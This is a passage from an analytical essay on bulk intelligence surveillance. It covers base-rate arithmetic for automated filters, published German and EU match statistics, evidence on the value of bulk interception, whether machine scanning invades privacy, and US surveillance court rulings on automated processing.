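The published procedures are much less specific about a foreigner who turns out to provide no useful intelligence. The unredacted text sets no deadline for an analyst to reconsider whether the target still provides intelligence, though internal rules may set one. The court doesn't check this at its annual renewal, because it reviews subjects and procedures without going through the names. An analyst who removes a target also risks blame if that person later proves dangerous, while the burden of monitoring a harmless person falls mostly on that person and everybody who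 writes to them.

### The people targets talk to

Surveillance of one person always collects messages from others. The *Washington Post* measured this in July 2014, using files from Snowden. *In NSA-intercepted data, those not targeted far outnumber the foreigners who are*, by Barton Gellman, Julie Tate and Ashkan Soltani, described about 160,000 email and instant-message conversations and 7,900 documents that the NSA had collected from more than 11,000 online accounts between 2009 and 2012.

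Nine out of ten account holders were not targets. Nearly half of the files contained names, addresses or other details that the NSA had marked as belonging to Americans. NSA staff had masked more than 65,000 of these references to protect privacy, but the reporters found almost 900 more email addresses that they could strongly link to Americans. The collection still held many files that analysts had described as useless, including some about love affairs, mental-health crises and worries about money.

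The reporters also found that some decisions about nationality rested on weak evidence. One analyst concluded that a target was foreign because he wrote his emails in a foreign language, which millions of Americans also do.

The nine-in-ten figure doesn't by itself show that the NSA chose its targets badly. A target who exchanges messages with nine people produces that ratio, however dangerous the target is. The files also contained valuable intelligence. For example, months of following more than 50 alias accounts led to the capture of Umar Patek, a suspect in the 2002 Bali bombings. The stronger criticism is that the NSA kept intimate conversations that its own analysts considered worthless.

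The files were not a random sample of everything the NSA collected, and they predate the end of "about" collection. The reporters still applied the ratio to the official estimate of the number of targets at the time and got nearly 900,000 accounts, counting both targets and others. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 3.5 million. This is a rough estimate at best, because a target may be a group or have several accounts.

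There is no better official figure. In their guide to Section 702, the US agencies say they have been unable to estimate accurately how often they incidentally collect Americans' communications. One difficulty is that, to find out who is American, analysts may have to investigate people whose messages they would otherwise never open. An agency could limit that intrusion by checking a small random sample, as the NSA did when the court asked how many domestic messages the agency was collecting.

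### What a human reviewer adds

A human reviewer can recognise an innocent explanation that the software cannot represent. But a reviewer can also have the right information and still reach the wrong conclusion, as the NSA's slide on the journalist Ahmad Zaidan showed.

Reviewers also need time. If the fourteen case officers at France's oversight commission each worked 1,700 hours a year and did nothing else, they could spend about fourteen minutes on each of the roughly 100,000 requests it receives annually. That may be plenty for a routine renewal but far too little for a disputed identification. The NSA and GCHQ have not published how long their analysts spend on a match or a proposed target.

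The most detailed account of hurried review is *'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's 2024 article on Israel's war in Gaza, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Its reported signs of militancy included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often. Lavender chose people for attack, so its errors had far worse consequences than unnecessary surveillance.

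According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90% were correct. The army then allowed officers to rely on the lists without examining the underlying data each time. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person and described having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers mainly checked that the person was a man, because the militant groups had no women in their armed wings.

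This check could reveal that a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not that it had passed to his brother. It also could not identify a male civil defence worker who had been marked because his behaviour resembled a militant's. If most of the wrongly marked people were men, the reviewers would have approved most of the errors, however carefully they listened to the voices.

The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The six officers who described the system spoke anonymously, and outsiders have not been able to inspect it. Still, their accounts were detailed, and the army's description of its rules doesn't establish how closely staff followed them under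 pressure. Lavender is evidence of how review can fail, but analysts who nominate surveillance targets usually work under less pressure, so we can't infer from it how often review fails at the NSA or GCHQ.

More time may not help if reviewers trust the machine too much. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists assessed 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

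An intelligence analyst may be in a worse position than the radiologists, because a doctor often learns later whether a patient had cancer, whereas an analyst may never learn whether a stranger was a courier. A high score also gives the analyst an excuse if acting on it proves wrong, and ignoring one is harder to defend after an attack. Agencies could measure the problem by adding records of people known to be harmless to the list, giving them high scores, and counting how many the analysts pass on. Airports test their staff similarly by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

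Surveillance can also appear to confirm the suspicion that led to it. Suppose an agency monitors 500 people from one region and 50 from another, and 2% of each group send something that looks suspicious. It will find ten people from the first region and one from the second. If it treats those totals as a measure of danger, it will keep monitoring ten times as many people from the first region as from the second, and next year's results will seem to prove it right. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the same effect mathematically for police patrols. A program that learned from the crimes police discovered kept sending officers back to the same districts, regardless of the true crime rates.

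Contact chaining can have a similar effect on individuals. Once Tomas is a target, his shipping agent becomes a target's contact. If an analyst records the agent as an "associate", the next person to call the agent seems to be in touch with a known associate, although nobody has found anything against either of them. The NSA's requirement to cite a source helps, because a reviewer can trace the claim back and find that it rests on one phone call. This works only if the reviewer reads the source instead of just checking that the analyst cited one.

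Ensign and colleagues found that they could prevent the loop by correcting the data for how heavily police had patrolled each district. An intelligence agency could similarly divide its findings by the number of people it monitored, which in the example gives 2% for both regions. But it would have no findings for the kinds of people it never monitors. To learn how often those people send suspicious messages, it would have to examine the communications of some of them chosen at random, without any reason to suspect them.

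## How often the screening is wrong, and what it finds

Automatic screening can flag innocent people or miss people who should be monitored. Its critics worry mostly about the first error, and much of their case is arithmetic that anyone can check.

### Why rare targets produce mostly wrong matches

Precision, the share of matches that are correct, depends on three numbers. Recall is the share of real targets that the filter finds. The false-positive rate is the share of everybody else that it picks out wrongly. The base rate is the share of real targets among all the people it screens. The formula is:

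precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose an agency screens 50 million people, of whom 500 are real targets, with a filter that has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The filter finds 450 of the 500 targets. It also picks out 0.1% of the other 49,999,500 people, which is about 50,000. Precision is therefore 450 ÷ 50,450, or 0.9%, which means that about 111 of every 112 people the filter picks out are not targets.

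Somebody the filter picks out has less than a 1% chance of being a target, even though the filter correctly clears 99.9% of innocent people. A minister who hears the 99.9% figure may wrongly conclude that anybody it picks out is almost certainly guilty. Better recall would hardly help, because a filter that found all 500 targets and made the same mistakes about everybody else would still have a precision of only 1%.

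A higher base rate makes the filter much more precise. Suppose the agency applies the same filter to 5,000 people who have been in contact with known targets, and 50 of the 5,000 are targets themselves. It finds 45 of the 50 and wrongly picks out about five others, so its precision is about 90%. This is a good reason to search outwards from known suspects, although such a search can't find a plotter who has no contact with any of them.

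The false-positive rate of 0.1% is only an illustration, and the NSA's SKYNET tests produced rates both above and below it. The number of innocent people affected also depends on how often the agency runs the filter. If the filter runs every month and wrongly flags the same people each time, the total stays at 50,000. If the errors fall on people at random each month, it will have flagged nearly 600,000 innocent people after a year.

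### Adding a second test

Suppose the filter looks for suspicious travel, and the agency then tests the 50,450 matches for suspicious phone contacts. The contacts test has the same 90% recall and 0.1% false-positive rate.

If the errors of the two tests are independent, an innocent person who travels suspiciously is no more likely than other innocent people to have suspicious contacts. The second test then flags only about 50 of the 50,000 innocent people flagged by the first, along with 405 of the 450 real targets. Precision rises from 0.9% to 89%. But recall falls, because the agency now misses 95 of the 500 targets instead of 50.

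But often the errors aren't independent. Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whom SKYNET ranked highly, travelled like a courier because he interviewed militants. He presumably also phoned people who could put him in touch with them, so a test of his contacts might well have wrongly flagged him too. The table shows how precision changes as more of the innocent people pass the contacts test. Real targets pass it 90% of the time in every row.

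| Innocent matches that pass the contacts test | Innocent people left | Real targets left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 50 | 405 | 89% |
| 1% | 500 | 405 | 45% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 405 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 405 | 1.6% |

So a second test is useful only to the extent that it adds new information. Another measure of Zaidan's movements would have added almost none, but knowing who employed him could have explained all of those movements.

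### The critics and the agencies' reply

Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the best-known version of the critics' case in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They compared searching for terrorists with searching for credit card fraud. Banks see many frauds every year, so their software has plenty of examples to learn from, and a mistake usually means a phone call to the customer. Terrorist attacks are too few and too varied to give a reliable pattern, and a mistake can do far more harm to an innocent person.

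Jonas and Harper did not object to using data to follow leads from known suspects. They argued that this could have exposed some of the September 11 hijackers, since the government was looking for two of them before the attacks and others shared addresses or phone numbers with those two. In terms of the formula, they wanted agencies to search where the base rate is high.

A National Research Council committee reached a similar conclusion in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), calling the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". The committee accepted that data mining could help analysts decide where to look, provided that people checked the results, although its report is sometimes cited as finding data mining useless against terrorism.

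Agencies reply that they combine several criteria and that an analyst reviews a match before anything happens to the person. If an analyst spent an hour on each of the 50,450 matches in the example, about 30 analysts could check them all in a year. A government would probably think 30 salaries worth paying to find 450 real plotters. Low precision alone doesn't make a filter useless, and critics who cite only the 0.9% figure leave out the analysts' review, which is supposed to weed out the false matches.

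The reply is weaker than it looks because it assumes the screening would find 450 plotters. An agency that learned its pattern from a handful of cases has little idea of its recall, so its 30 analysts may check 50,000 innocent people and find few plotters. An hour may also be too short to distinguish an innocent person from a plotter who is trying to look innocent. Even clearing those 50,000 people intrudes on their privacy, because analysts have to look into their lives.

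The critics' arithmetic is right about software that searches a whole population and decides by itself who is a terrorist, but it doesn't refute a system that checks each match against different evidence. Which description fits a real programme depends on how many matches remain after each stage. Most agencies keep these numbers secret, but Germany used to publish them for one of its programmes.

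### What Germany published

Under the G 10 Act, the BND searches international communications, including those with one end in Germany, for terms connected with dangers such as terrorism and weapons proliferation. A panel of members of parliament reports on these searches every year, but its figures don't cover the BND's surveillance of communications between foreigners abroad, which falls under another law.

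| Year | Communications matched | Relevant, in the BND's judgement | Relevant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 37.3 million | 213 | 1 in 175,000 |
| 2011 | 2.9 million | 290 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 2012 | 852,000 | 288 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 2013 | 15,400 | 118 | 1 in 130 |
| 2021 | 691 | not published | unknown |
| 2022 | 543 | not published | unknown |

The panel blamed the 2010 peak on a worldwide wave of spam, and the BND then improved its automatic selection. Between 2010 and 2012, matches fell by about 98% while relevant items rose from 213 to 288. The BND had evidently been storing tens of millions of communications it could have excluded without any visible loss.

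Critics can point out that more than 99% of the matches were still irrelevant in 2013, even after a drastic clean-up. Defenders can answer that better rules removed nearly all the junk, as they had said combined criteria would. Relevant items fell to 118 in 2013, which may be because the stricter filter had begun to miss things or because there was less to find. Nobody counted the relevant messages that the filter discarded, so it's impossible to tell which.

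The Bundestag published how many matches there were in 2021 and how many intelligence reports the BND wrote from them: 45 on proliferation, ten on people smuggling and four on terrorism. For 2022, the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's *Bericht über die Durchführung des Gesetzes* (2024) gives 22 reports from 543 matches. The ratio of reports to matches was about 9% in 2021 and 4% in 2022, but it doesn't measure precision, because one report may draw on several messages and a relevant message may never lead to a report.

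In the second half of 2022, the BND was authorized to use 1,286 search terms but matched only 192 communications. Unless single messages often contained many different terms, most of the terms matched nothing. That could be good for privacy, since a term that matches nothing affects nobody, but it makes the contrast with 2010 even greater.

In *Informationsumfang im Berichtswesen zu Eingriffen der Nachrichtendienste in die Grundrechte*, a list of questions from the Left party in the Bundestag, Bünger, Achelwilm and colleagues (2026) asked how many matches from 2022 and 2023 the BND had found relevant. They argued that the public has a strong interest in this information because courts have so little control over the agencies. In an answer with the same title, the Bundesregierung, Germany's federal government, refused to give the number but confirmed that the oversight panel still receives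 it twice a year.

The government said that details about its methods could help targets change how they communicate, and that a breakdown by subject would show where the agencies concentrate their resources. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the number of search terms on terrorism or smuggling, which the Left had also asked for, but a poor one for withholding a single total for all subjects. It is hard to see how learning that 5% of the BND's matches were useful, rather than 20%, would help a smuggler evade it. The panel also published comparable figures for years.

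### Air passengers

Checks on air passengers provide a second set of published figures. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data to a government unit in each member state. Software compares the data with police databases, such as lists of wanted people, and can apply rules that describe suspicious bookings. An official must review each match before passing it to the police or another authority.

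In its 2020 review of the directive, the European Commission reported that the software picked out 59 of every 10,000 passengers in 2019, and that officials passed on 11 of them and dropped the other 48. The EU's Court of Justice later noted that at least five out of six people matched in 2018 and 2019 were false positives.

Early results from Germany were much worse. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported in April 2019 that the system had checked about 1.2 million passengers in its first seven months and produced 94,098 matches. Officials confirmed 277 of them, or 0.3%. Many people share a name with somebody on a police list, and booking data often lacks the date of birth that would tell them apart.

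The agencies argue that a second look takes little effort, and these figures support that argument better than anything the agencies have published about intercepted messages. An official who finds the passenger's date of birth can usually resolve a mistaken name match in minutes, because the date played no part in the match. It is much harder to clear somebody whose travel pattern resembles a smuggler's. The Commission's percentages combine both kinds of match, so they probably make the behavioural rules look more reliable than they are.

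Officials passed on 11 passengers in every 10,000 because they thought the matches deserved further attention, and not all of those passengers were criminals. Counting everyone whom officials pass on as a success makes precision look much better than counting only people whom the police arrest, and comparisons between programmes often go wrong on this point.

### The BND's nationality filter

When the BND monitors foreigners abroad, it must try to remove messages involving Germans or people in Germany. Its filtering software looks for signs such as the country code +49, web addresses ending in .de, and internet addresses located in Germany. It also has a list of foreign-looking numbers and accounts that the BND knows belong to Germans.

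The government's figure of 98% covers only one of these signs, the country the software assigns to an internet address. If the rate holds for German addresses, the software places 200,000 of every 10 million connections from Germany in another country. Other signs may reveal some of these mistakes. But a German on holiday in Istanbul who uses an American email service has a Turkish internet address and no German domain, so the software can locate the connection correctly and still fail to recognise a person whom the law protects.

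A filter can also have a high accuracy rate and still be useless if the messages it looks for are rare. Suppose 1% of the messages on a foreign cable involve Germans. Software that labelled every message "foreign" would be right 99% of the time but protect no Germans. The useful figure would be the filter's recall, meaning the share of protected messages it catches, which the 98% doesn't provide.

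The mistakes probably aren't spread evenly, either, so the filter may protect most people almost perfectly and a few hardly at all. Somebody in Germany whose employer routes all its traffic through Dublin will appear to be in Ireland every time. If the mistakes were independent, a person in Germany who connected 100 times would almost certainly have some connections misplaced and most located correctly.

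The Bundestag's report for 2021 records five cases in which the BND's foreign surveillance caught communications that German law protects. The BND told two of the people affected and postponed telling the other three. The total can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and may leave out data that the BND deleted as soon as it noticed the mistake.

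### What the agencies have found

Anderson's examination of GCHQ's cases, in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), is the most thorough public study of what bulk interception achieves. He concluded that GCHQ had a proven operational case for bulk interception. According to a notice from his barristers' chambers, *Report of Bulk Powers Review published* (Brick Court Chambers, 2016), he found a proven case for three of the four bulk powers he reviewed and a "distinct (but not yet proven)" case for the fourth, which allows agencies to hack many devices at once.

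Some of his best examples don't involve terrorism. Professional Security, a trade magazine, describes a case in which GCHQ used bulk interception to identify malware that a criminal gang abroad had placed on an important British computer network. Police later made arrests. Automatic filters are probably better suited to finding malware than to finding plotters, because copies of a malicious program contain recognisable code and there is no innocent reason for a computer to run it.

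Anderson's team also asked in each case whether GCHQ could have used targeted interception, human sources or, for cybercrime, commercial security products instead of bulk interception. When GCHQ had used metadata to find an account and then read its messages under a bulk warrant, the team asked why it hadn't applied for a targeted warrant at that point. Anderson concluded that the alternatives, where they existed, were often slower, riskier, more expensive, more intrusive or less effective.

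"The Value of Bulk Passive", an internal GCHQ document that Anderson read, said that without bulk interception the agency would be "limited to basic contact chaining" and would struggle to notice when targets moved to new technology. This is better evidence than a press release because it was written for colleagues, although officials also have reasons to defend their programmes internally. Other internal papers described encryption as a serious threat to the value of bulk interception. That was in 2016, and it is hard to judge from outside how much of that value remains.

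William Binney, a former NSA official, argued that agencies are overwhelmed when they collect too much data. Anderson agreed that an agency works better if it reduces the volume quickly, but he found that GCHQ was already using sophisticated filters to do this. Germany's figures for 2010 support Binney's concern.

The scope of the *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) limits what it can prove. In a statement accompanying the report, Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, stressed that he had examined only the operational case for the powers, including whether other methods could have worked as well. Liberty complained that he had therefore drawn no conclusion about whether the powers were necessary. The government had not asked him to judge whether the powers, even if useful, intruded too much. It had commissioned the review, at the Opposition's request, to inform Parliament's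 work on the bill that contained the powers.

The other limit is that GCHQ chose Anderson's cases, so they can't show how often it searched and found nothing. They do show that bulk interception sometimes works.

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had access to classified files, reached opposite conclusions about two programmes. In its 2014 report on the NSA's bulk collection of American phone records, the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case, the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He had no part in planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

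Congress replaced that programme in 2015 with a narrower one, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to a suspect. The board reported in 2020 that the replacement had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information the bureau didn't already have. One of those two cases led to an investigation.

The board's 2014 report on Section 702 was far more favourable. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism relied at least partly on information from Section 702. In about 30 cases, that information first alerted the government to unknown terrorists or plots. The best-known case is that of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway. In 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to it asking for urgent advice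 on making explosives. The FBI identified Zazi as the sender.

The NSA found Zazi because he wrote to the courier's email address, which it already knew. Defenders of bulk interception often cite the case, but it is evidence for strong selectors, such as known addresses, because no software had to recognise his message as suspicious among millions of others. It also shows that address matching can find people an agency doesn't already know about.

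The board's two findings about phone records don't refute Anderson, because the programmes differed. The American records mainly covered calls inside the United States, where the FBI could use many other legal powers. GCHQ was looking for people abroad, where it had far fewer other sources, so the same technique could easily add much more in Afghanistan than in San Diego.

The American record also shows why outside checks matter. In 2013 officials credited the NSA's surveillance programmes with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots and other terrorist activities. When senators asked about phone records, the agency's deputy director could name only one case that came close to depending on them. The figure of 54 combined two programmes of very different value and counted any contribution, however small. Only people with classified access could have separated the two programmes' contributions.

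### Why agencies seldom measure what they miss

An agency can estimate precision by examining a sample of its matches. Estimating recall is much harder, because the agency has to know how many real targets were among the people or messages the filter did not flag.

In the example of 50 million people, the travel filter misses 50 targets and correctly ignores almost everybody else, so about one in a million of the people it ignores is a target. If investigators examined 10,000 of those people at random, they would have only about a 1% chance of finding even one target. They would need to examine 3 million to expect to find three. That would cost far more than the filter and intrude on millions of innocent people whom the filter had ignored. For messages, such a check may also be impossible, since systems like GCHQ's discard what doesn't match.

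Agencies can test the filter on known targets instead, as NSA staff did with their seven couriers. But the targets an agency has found may be more careless or better connected than those it hasn't, so a filter that recognises 90% of them could still miss almost all the others.

Another method estimates how many people a filter misses by comparing its results with those of a separate source. Suppose human informants identify 60 members of a network, a filter identifies 50, and 30 names appear on both lists. The filter has found half of the informants' 60 names. If it has also found half of all members, the network has about 100. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones they catch later. The two lists must again be independent. If informants and filters both tend to find the talkative members, the lists will overlap too much,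 and the agency will underestimate how many quiet members it has missed.

Attacks reveal some misses. In 2013, two men murdered the British soldier Lee Rigby in London. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reported the following year that one of the killers had discussed murdering a soldier in an online exchange five months before the attack. The agencies learned of the exchange only after the attack, although MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had previously investigated both men.

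Such inquiries are valuable, but they examine only people who went on to attack. No count of failures includes plotters who give up or spies who are never caught. An agency's recall can therefore look excellent in a quiet year even if its filter found nobody.

### What a wrong match costs

A false-positive rate counts every mistake equally, but the harm from each depends on what happens next. If software picks out Marta's pump order and another program discards it a second later, she is barely harmed. If an analyst opens it, a stranger has read her business email. If the agency records her as a suspect and shares her name, she may have trouble at airports for years without knowing why.

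Rahinah Ibrahim's case shows how long a mistake can last. She was a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University when police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005 and stopped her from boarding a flight. An FBI agent had put her on the American no-fly list by filling in a form incorrectly. She sued, and the government fought the case for years. The agent admitted the mistake under questioning in 2013, and a federal judge ruled in her favour in 2014. The error was human, but a filter's false match can be just as hard to remove once it reaches a watch list.

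An error rate that is acceptable at the filter can therefore be unacceptable at the watch list. With independent tests, the earlier example ended with 405 real targets and 50 innocent people, a high precision of 89%. If the agency put all 455 people under surveillance, read their messages and warned other governments about them, the 50 innocent people would still suffer more than most of the 50,000 whom the travel test picked out and the contacts test cleared.

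Someone who knows about a mistake can try to correct it, as Ibrahim did, but most people under secret surveillance never learn that they were monitored. German law generally requires the agencies to tell people once the surveillance has ended, with exceptions for secrecy. In 2022 the agencies considered 1,158 people and organisations that they had stopped monitoring individually, according to the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium. They decided to tell 187, postponed the decision for 761 and received permission never to tell another 67. In most of the remaining cases they couldn't tell anyone, because the person had died, had used a false identity or remained only partly identified.

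## Whether a machine's reading invades privacy

A filter compared Marta's birthday email to her sister with a list of search terms, found no match and deleted it. No analyst opened the email and nobody put her on a watch list. Many defenders of bulk interception say that she lost no privacy. If they are right, a government has to justify opening the small share of messages that its analysts read, but it doesn't have to justify scanning the rest.

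### The argument from human observation

The argument is that people lose privacy only when another person learns something about them, so the sender of a message loses no privacy if only software has handled it.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, gave the best-known version of the argument that sifting data by computer does not invade privacy. Writing in the *Washington Post* in December 2005, days after the press revealed that the NSA was wiretapping without warrants, he reasoned that "a computer is not a sentient being" and that sifting keeps most private data away from intelligence officers. The only good reason he saw to stop officers from reading the rest was the fear that a government would use it to blackmail or intimidate its opponents.

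Legal scholars have since developed the idea, and *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 student note in the *Texas Law Review*, collects several versions. Matthew Tokson argues that the harm comes from exposure to another person, who can judge us and impose social sanctions. Bruce Boyden says a computer cannot spy by itself but is a tool people use to spy on each other. Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in digital searches, applies the idea to the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches in the United States. He reads the Supreme Court's decisions to mean that a search happens only when information reaches a human observer.

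The argument fits everyday experience quite well. Marta's email provider copies her messages between servers, scores them for spam and checks the attachments for viruses, and hardly anyone feels spied on by this. The argument also gives agencies a reason to filter precisely, because an analyst might open any irrelevant match.

### What capture gives the state

The philosopher Kevin Macnish argues that privacy is lost only when somebody learns something. He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find a stranger with it. If she hasn't read it, he has lost control of the diary for that time but hasn't lost any privacy.

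Suppose instead that the stranger is a police officer who photographs every page of the diary and locks the pictures in a safe without looking at them. Most people would want the pictures destroyed, because the officer could read them whenever he liked and they would have no way of knowing if he did. Macnish can reply that this is a different wrong, such as an abuse of power. That may be right, but then a practice can do harm without any loss of privacy, and defenders of bulk interception often infer "no harm" from "no loss of privacy".

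How much power the state gains depends on what it keeps. The filter deleted the birthday email, so nobody can read it next year, but the pump order is still in the database, where a new government with new enemies could search for it. The NSA's telegram programme shows that this worry is realistic. The agency's military predecessors began it to obtain the enciphered telegrams of foreign targets, but the NSA was already receiving Americans' telegrams when the Army asked for information about protesters in 1967.

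Kerr, the leading legal defender of the observation test, accepts part of this objection. The Fourth Amendment covers seizures as well as searches, and in 2010 he argued, reversing his earlier view, that copying data can be a seizure even if nobody looks at the copy.

A scan can reveal information even when it finds no match. Kerr's approach counts the facts that a scan reveals implicitly as well as those it reveals openly. If an agency scans every email sent from Porto for attempts to buy uranium and finds none, its analysts have learned something trivial about everyone in Porto. But if it scans the mail of a ten-person office for a declaration of loyalty to the president and gets nine matches, it learns that the tenth employee's mail contains no such declaration. That could harm the employee, although no one has opened any of their email.

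### Whether people read and write differently

People who believe they are under surveillance may also change what they do, whether or not anybody is looking. The German Federal Constitutional Court (1999) gave this as a reason for protecting telecommunications, since people who have to expect the state to intercept their messages may change what they say or stop exchanging opinions this way.

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, tested for such an effect in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). He chose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, based on a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He compared 32 months of page views from before and after June 2013, when the press published Snowden's first leaks. Using a method called interrupted time series, he fitted one trend to the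 months before the leaks and another to the months after, then tested whether monthly views changed suddenly at the break and whether the trend changed direction.

Monthly views of the Wikipedia articles Penney studied had been rising and reached about 3 million just before the leaks. Within two months they fell 27%, to about 2.2 million. They later dipped below 2 million and were still under 2.5 million at the end of the study, more than a year after the leaks. Penney also had people rate how much each subject would worry them if the government were watching, and views of the most worrying articles fell further. Views of a comparison group of articles about American security agencies fell much less, so a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic is unlikely to explain the drop.

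The study still can't show how many readers were frightened away. Penney had only monthly totals, so he couldn't distinguish people who were afraid to read about car bombs from people who had lost interest. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. The counts also left out visits to Wikipedia's mobile site at a time when readers were moving to phones, which could explain part of the long decline, though not a sudden drop. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches over the same period and found a fall of only about 5% for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government. The news probably put some people off these subjects, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

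The study is also hard to use against Posner because the news was about an agency that both collected messages and read them. Penney's results therefore can't separate fear of automatic scanning from fear of human analysts. A defender could say the remedy is to tell people, truthfully, that humans see almost none of what the agency collects. That would probably reassure few people, because outsiders can't check it.

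A reader who knows that software flags the phrase "car bomb" has a reason to avoid an article that contains it, since a match might lead an analyst to investigate. Mass scanning extends that worry to everyone. But a programme that stays secret discourages nobody, so the objection that surveillance changes behaviour applies only when people know about or suspect it.

### What the American surveillance court decided

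Software can also harm people without any observer. Tokson's observer matters partly because an observer can impose sanctions, and a program can do so too, by freezing an account, refusing a visa or putting a name on a list. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had to deal with this in 2023, when the NSA asked it to approve new rules for data collected under Section 702.

Before querying that data, analysts need a foreign intelligence purpose, search terms that are not too broad, and a recorded reason based on facts. The NSA's new rules exempted "processing" from these requirements, which covers any action needed to make raw data intelligible and any action started by a machine to "identify, curate, label, or organize" the data. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2023) gives labelling and indexing as examples, and explains that analysts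 often can't run a query until software has done this work.

The exemption has two limits. An action does not count as processing if it "presents information for human inspection", or if it "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention, even if no human inspects the information.

Suppose a program translates Marta's stored pump order, labels it "industrial equipment" and adds it to an index. That is processing. If the program puts the order at the top of an analyst's morning reading list, it is presenting information to a person. If it adds Marta to a list of suspected weapons buyers while the analysts are asleep, it is making affirmative use of what it found. The exemption covers neither of those actions. (The query rules mainly protect Americans, so Marta would benefit less from them than a customer in Ohio.)

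The court approved the rules on 11 April 2023. The statute contains no exemption for processing and defines a query as the use of terms to retrieve information. According to the *Texas Law Review* note, the court treated retrieval as the essential part of a query and counted everything from entering the terms to getting the results as one action. Labelled data has no effect until somebody retrieves it. In the court's view, the threat to privacy arises when information about an American is disclosed or used.

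The judge applied the same reasoning to a classified NSA system that automatically builds smaller datasets from a larger pool. The judge concluded that the system was not making queries, because analysts still had to query the smaller datasets under the usual rules, and those datasets were less likely to contain information about Americans. Under the Fourth Amendment, the court weighed the intrusion against the government's interest in foreign intelligence. It found the processing reasonable because it intrudes very little compared with human review and may even protect privacy.

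But the court did not go as far as Posner. It warned that automated analysis "could, without human inspection, significantly disadvantage U.S. persons". Its example, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, was an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list without human involvement.

A year later, the same court considered a new CIA tool meant to help staff "review large volumes of information efficiently", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*. The tool automatically mines and processes Section 702 data as it arrives. CIA analysts can choose to use it when they submit a query, and it returns only information related to their search terms. The CIA's rules had no exemption for processing, but the court extended its reasoning from the NSA case and held that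 the tool made no query by itself. ODNI (2024) summarised the ruling the same way. The student note suggests that the tool resembles a search engine with a language model, which is plausible, but the details are redacted.

The weak point in these rulings is the word "label". A program could label every stored message by subject, mood or the sender's likely politics, and this would seem to count as processing as long as the program showed nobody the result and took no action. The court answers that an analyst still needs a reason to retrieve anything. That requirement does protect people, but labels matter more than the court suggests, because they affect which messages an analyst sees. If software wrongly labels Marta's order "weapons procurement", every analyst who searches for that subject will find it and will have recorded a good reason for searching.

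The definition appears to have remained in place after later reviews. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the surveillance court noted that the NSA's query rules were identical to ones it had already approved.

The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal institute that wants stricter rules, describes an FBI "filtering" tool that let agents search Section 702 data for Americans' messages without recording reasons, obtaining approval or counting the searches. Justice Department overseers discovered the tool in August 2024, and the department said it had deactivated it by early 2025. According to press reports cited by the Brennan Center, the surveillance court then found that the FBI had been using another such tool, and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones.

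Wyden (2026), a senator on the intelligence committee, dates that ruling to 17 March 2026. The American Prospect (2026), relying on the *New York Times*, reported that the court had ordered the agencies to re-engineer the tools to follow the query rules. Laperruque (2026) complained in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the government was still withholding the ruling in late October, and the privacy group EPIC has sued for its release. Until the government releases it, outsiders can't tell how the agencies justified the tools. The 2023 reasoning gives little support to a filter that narrows the list on an analyst's screen, because a person then reads the results. According to the summary on Congress Docket, a Senate bill would settle part of the question by defining a query to include automated searches and searches of subsets of the data.

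### The German court's answer

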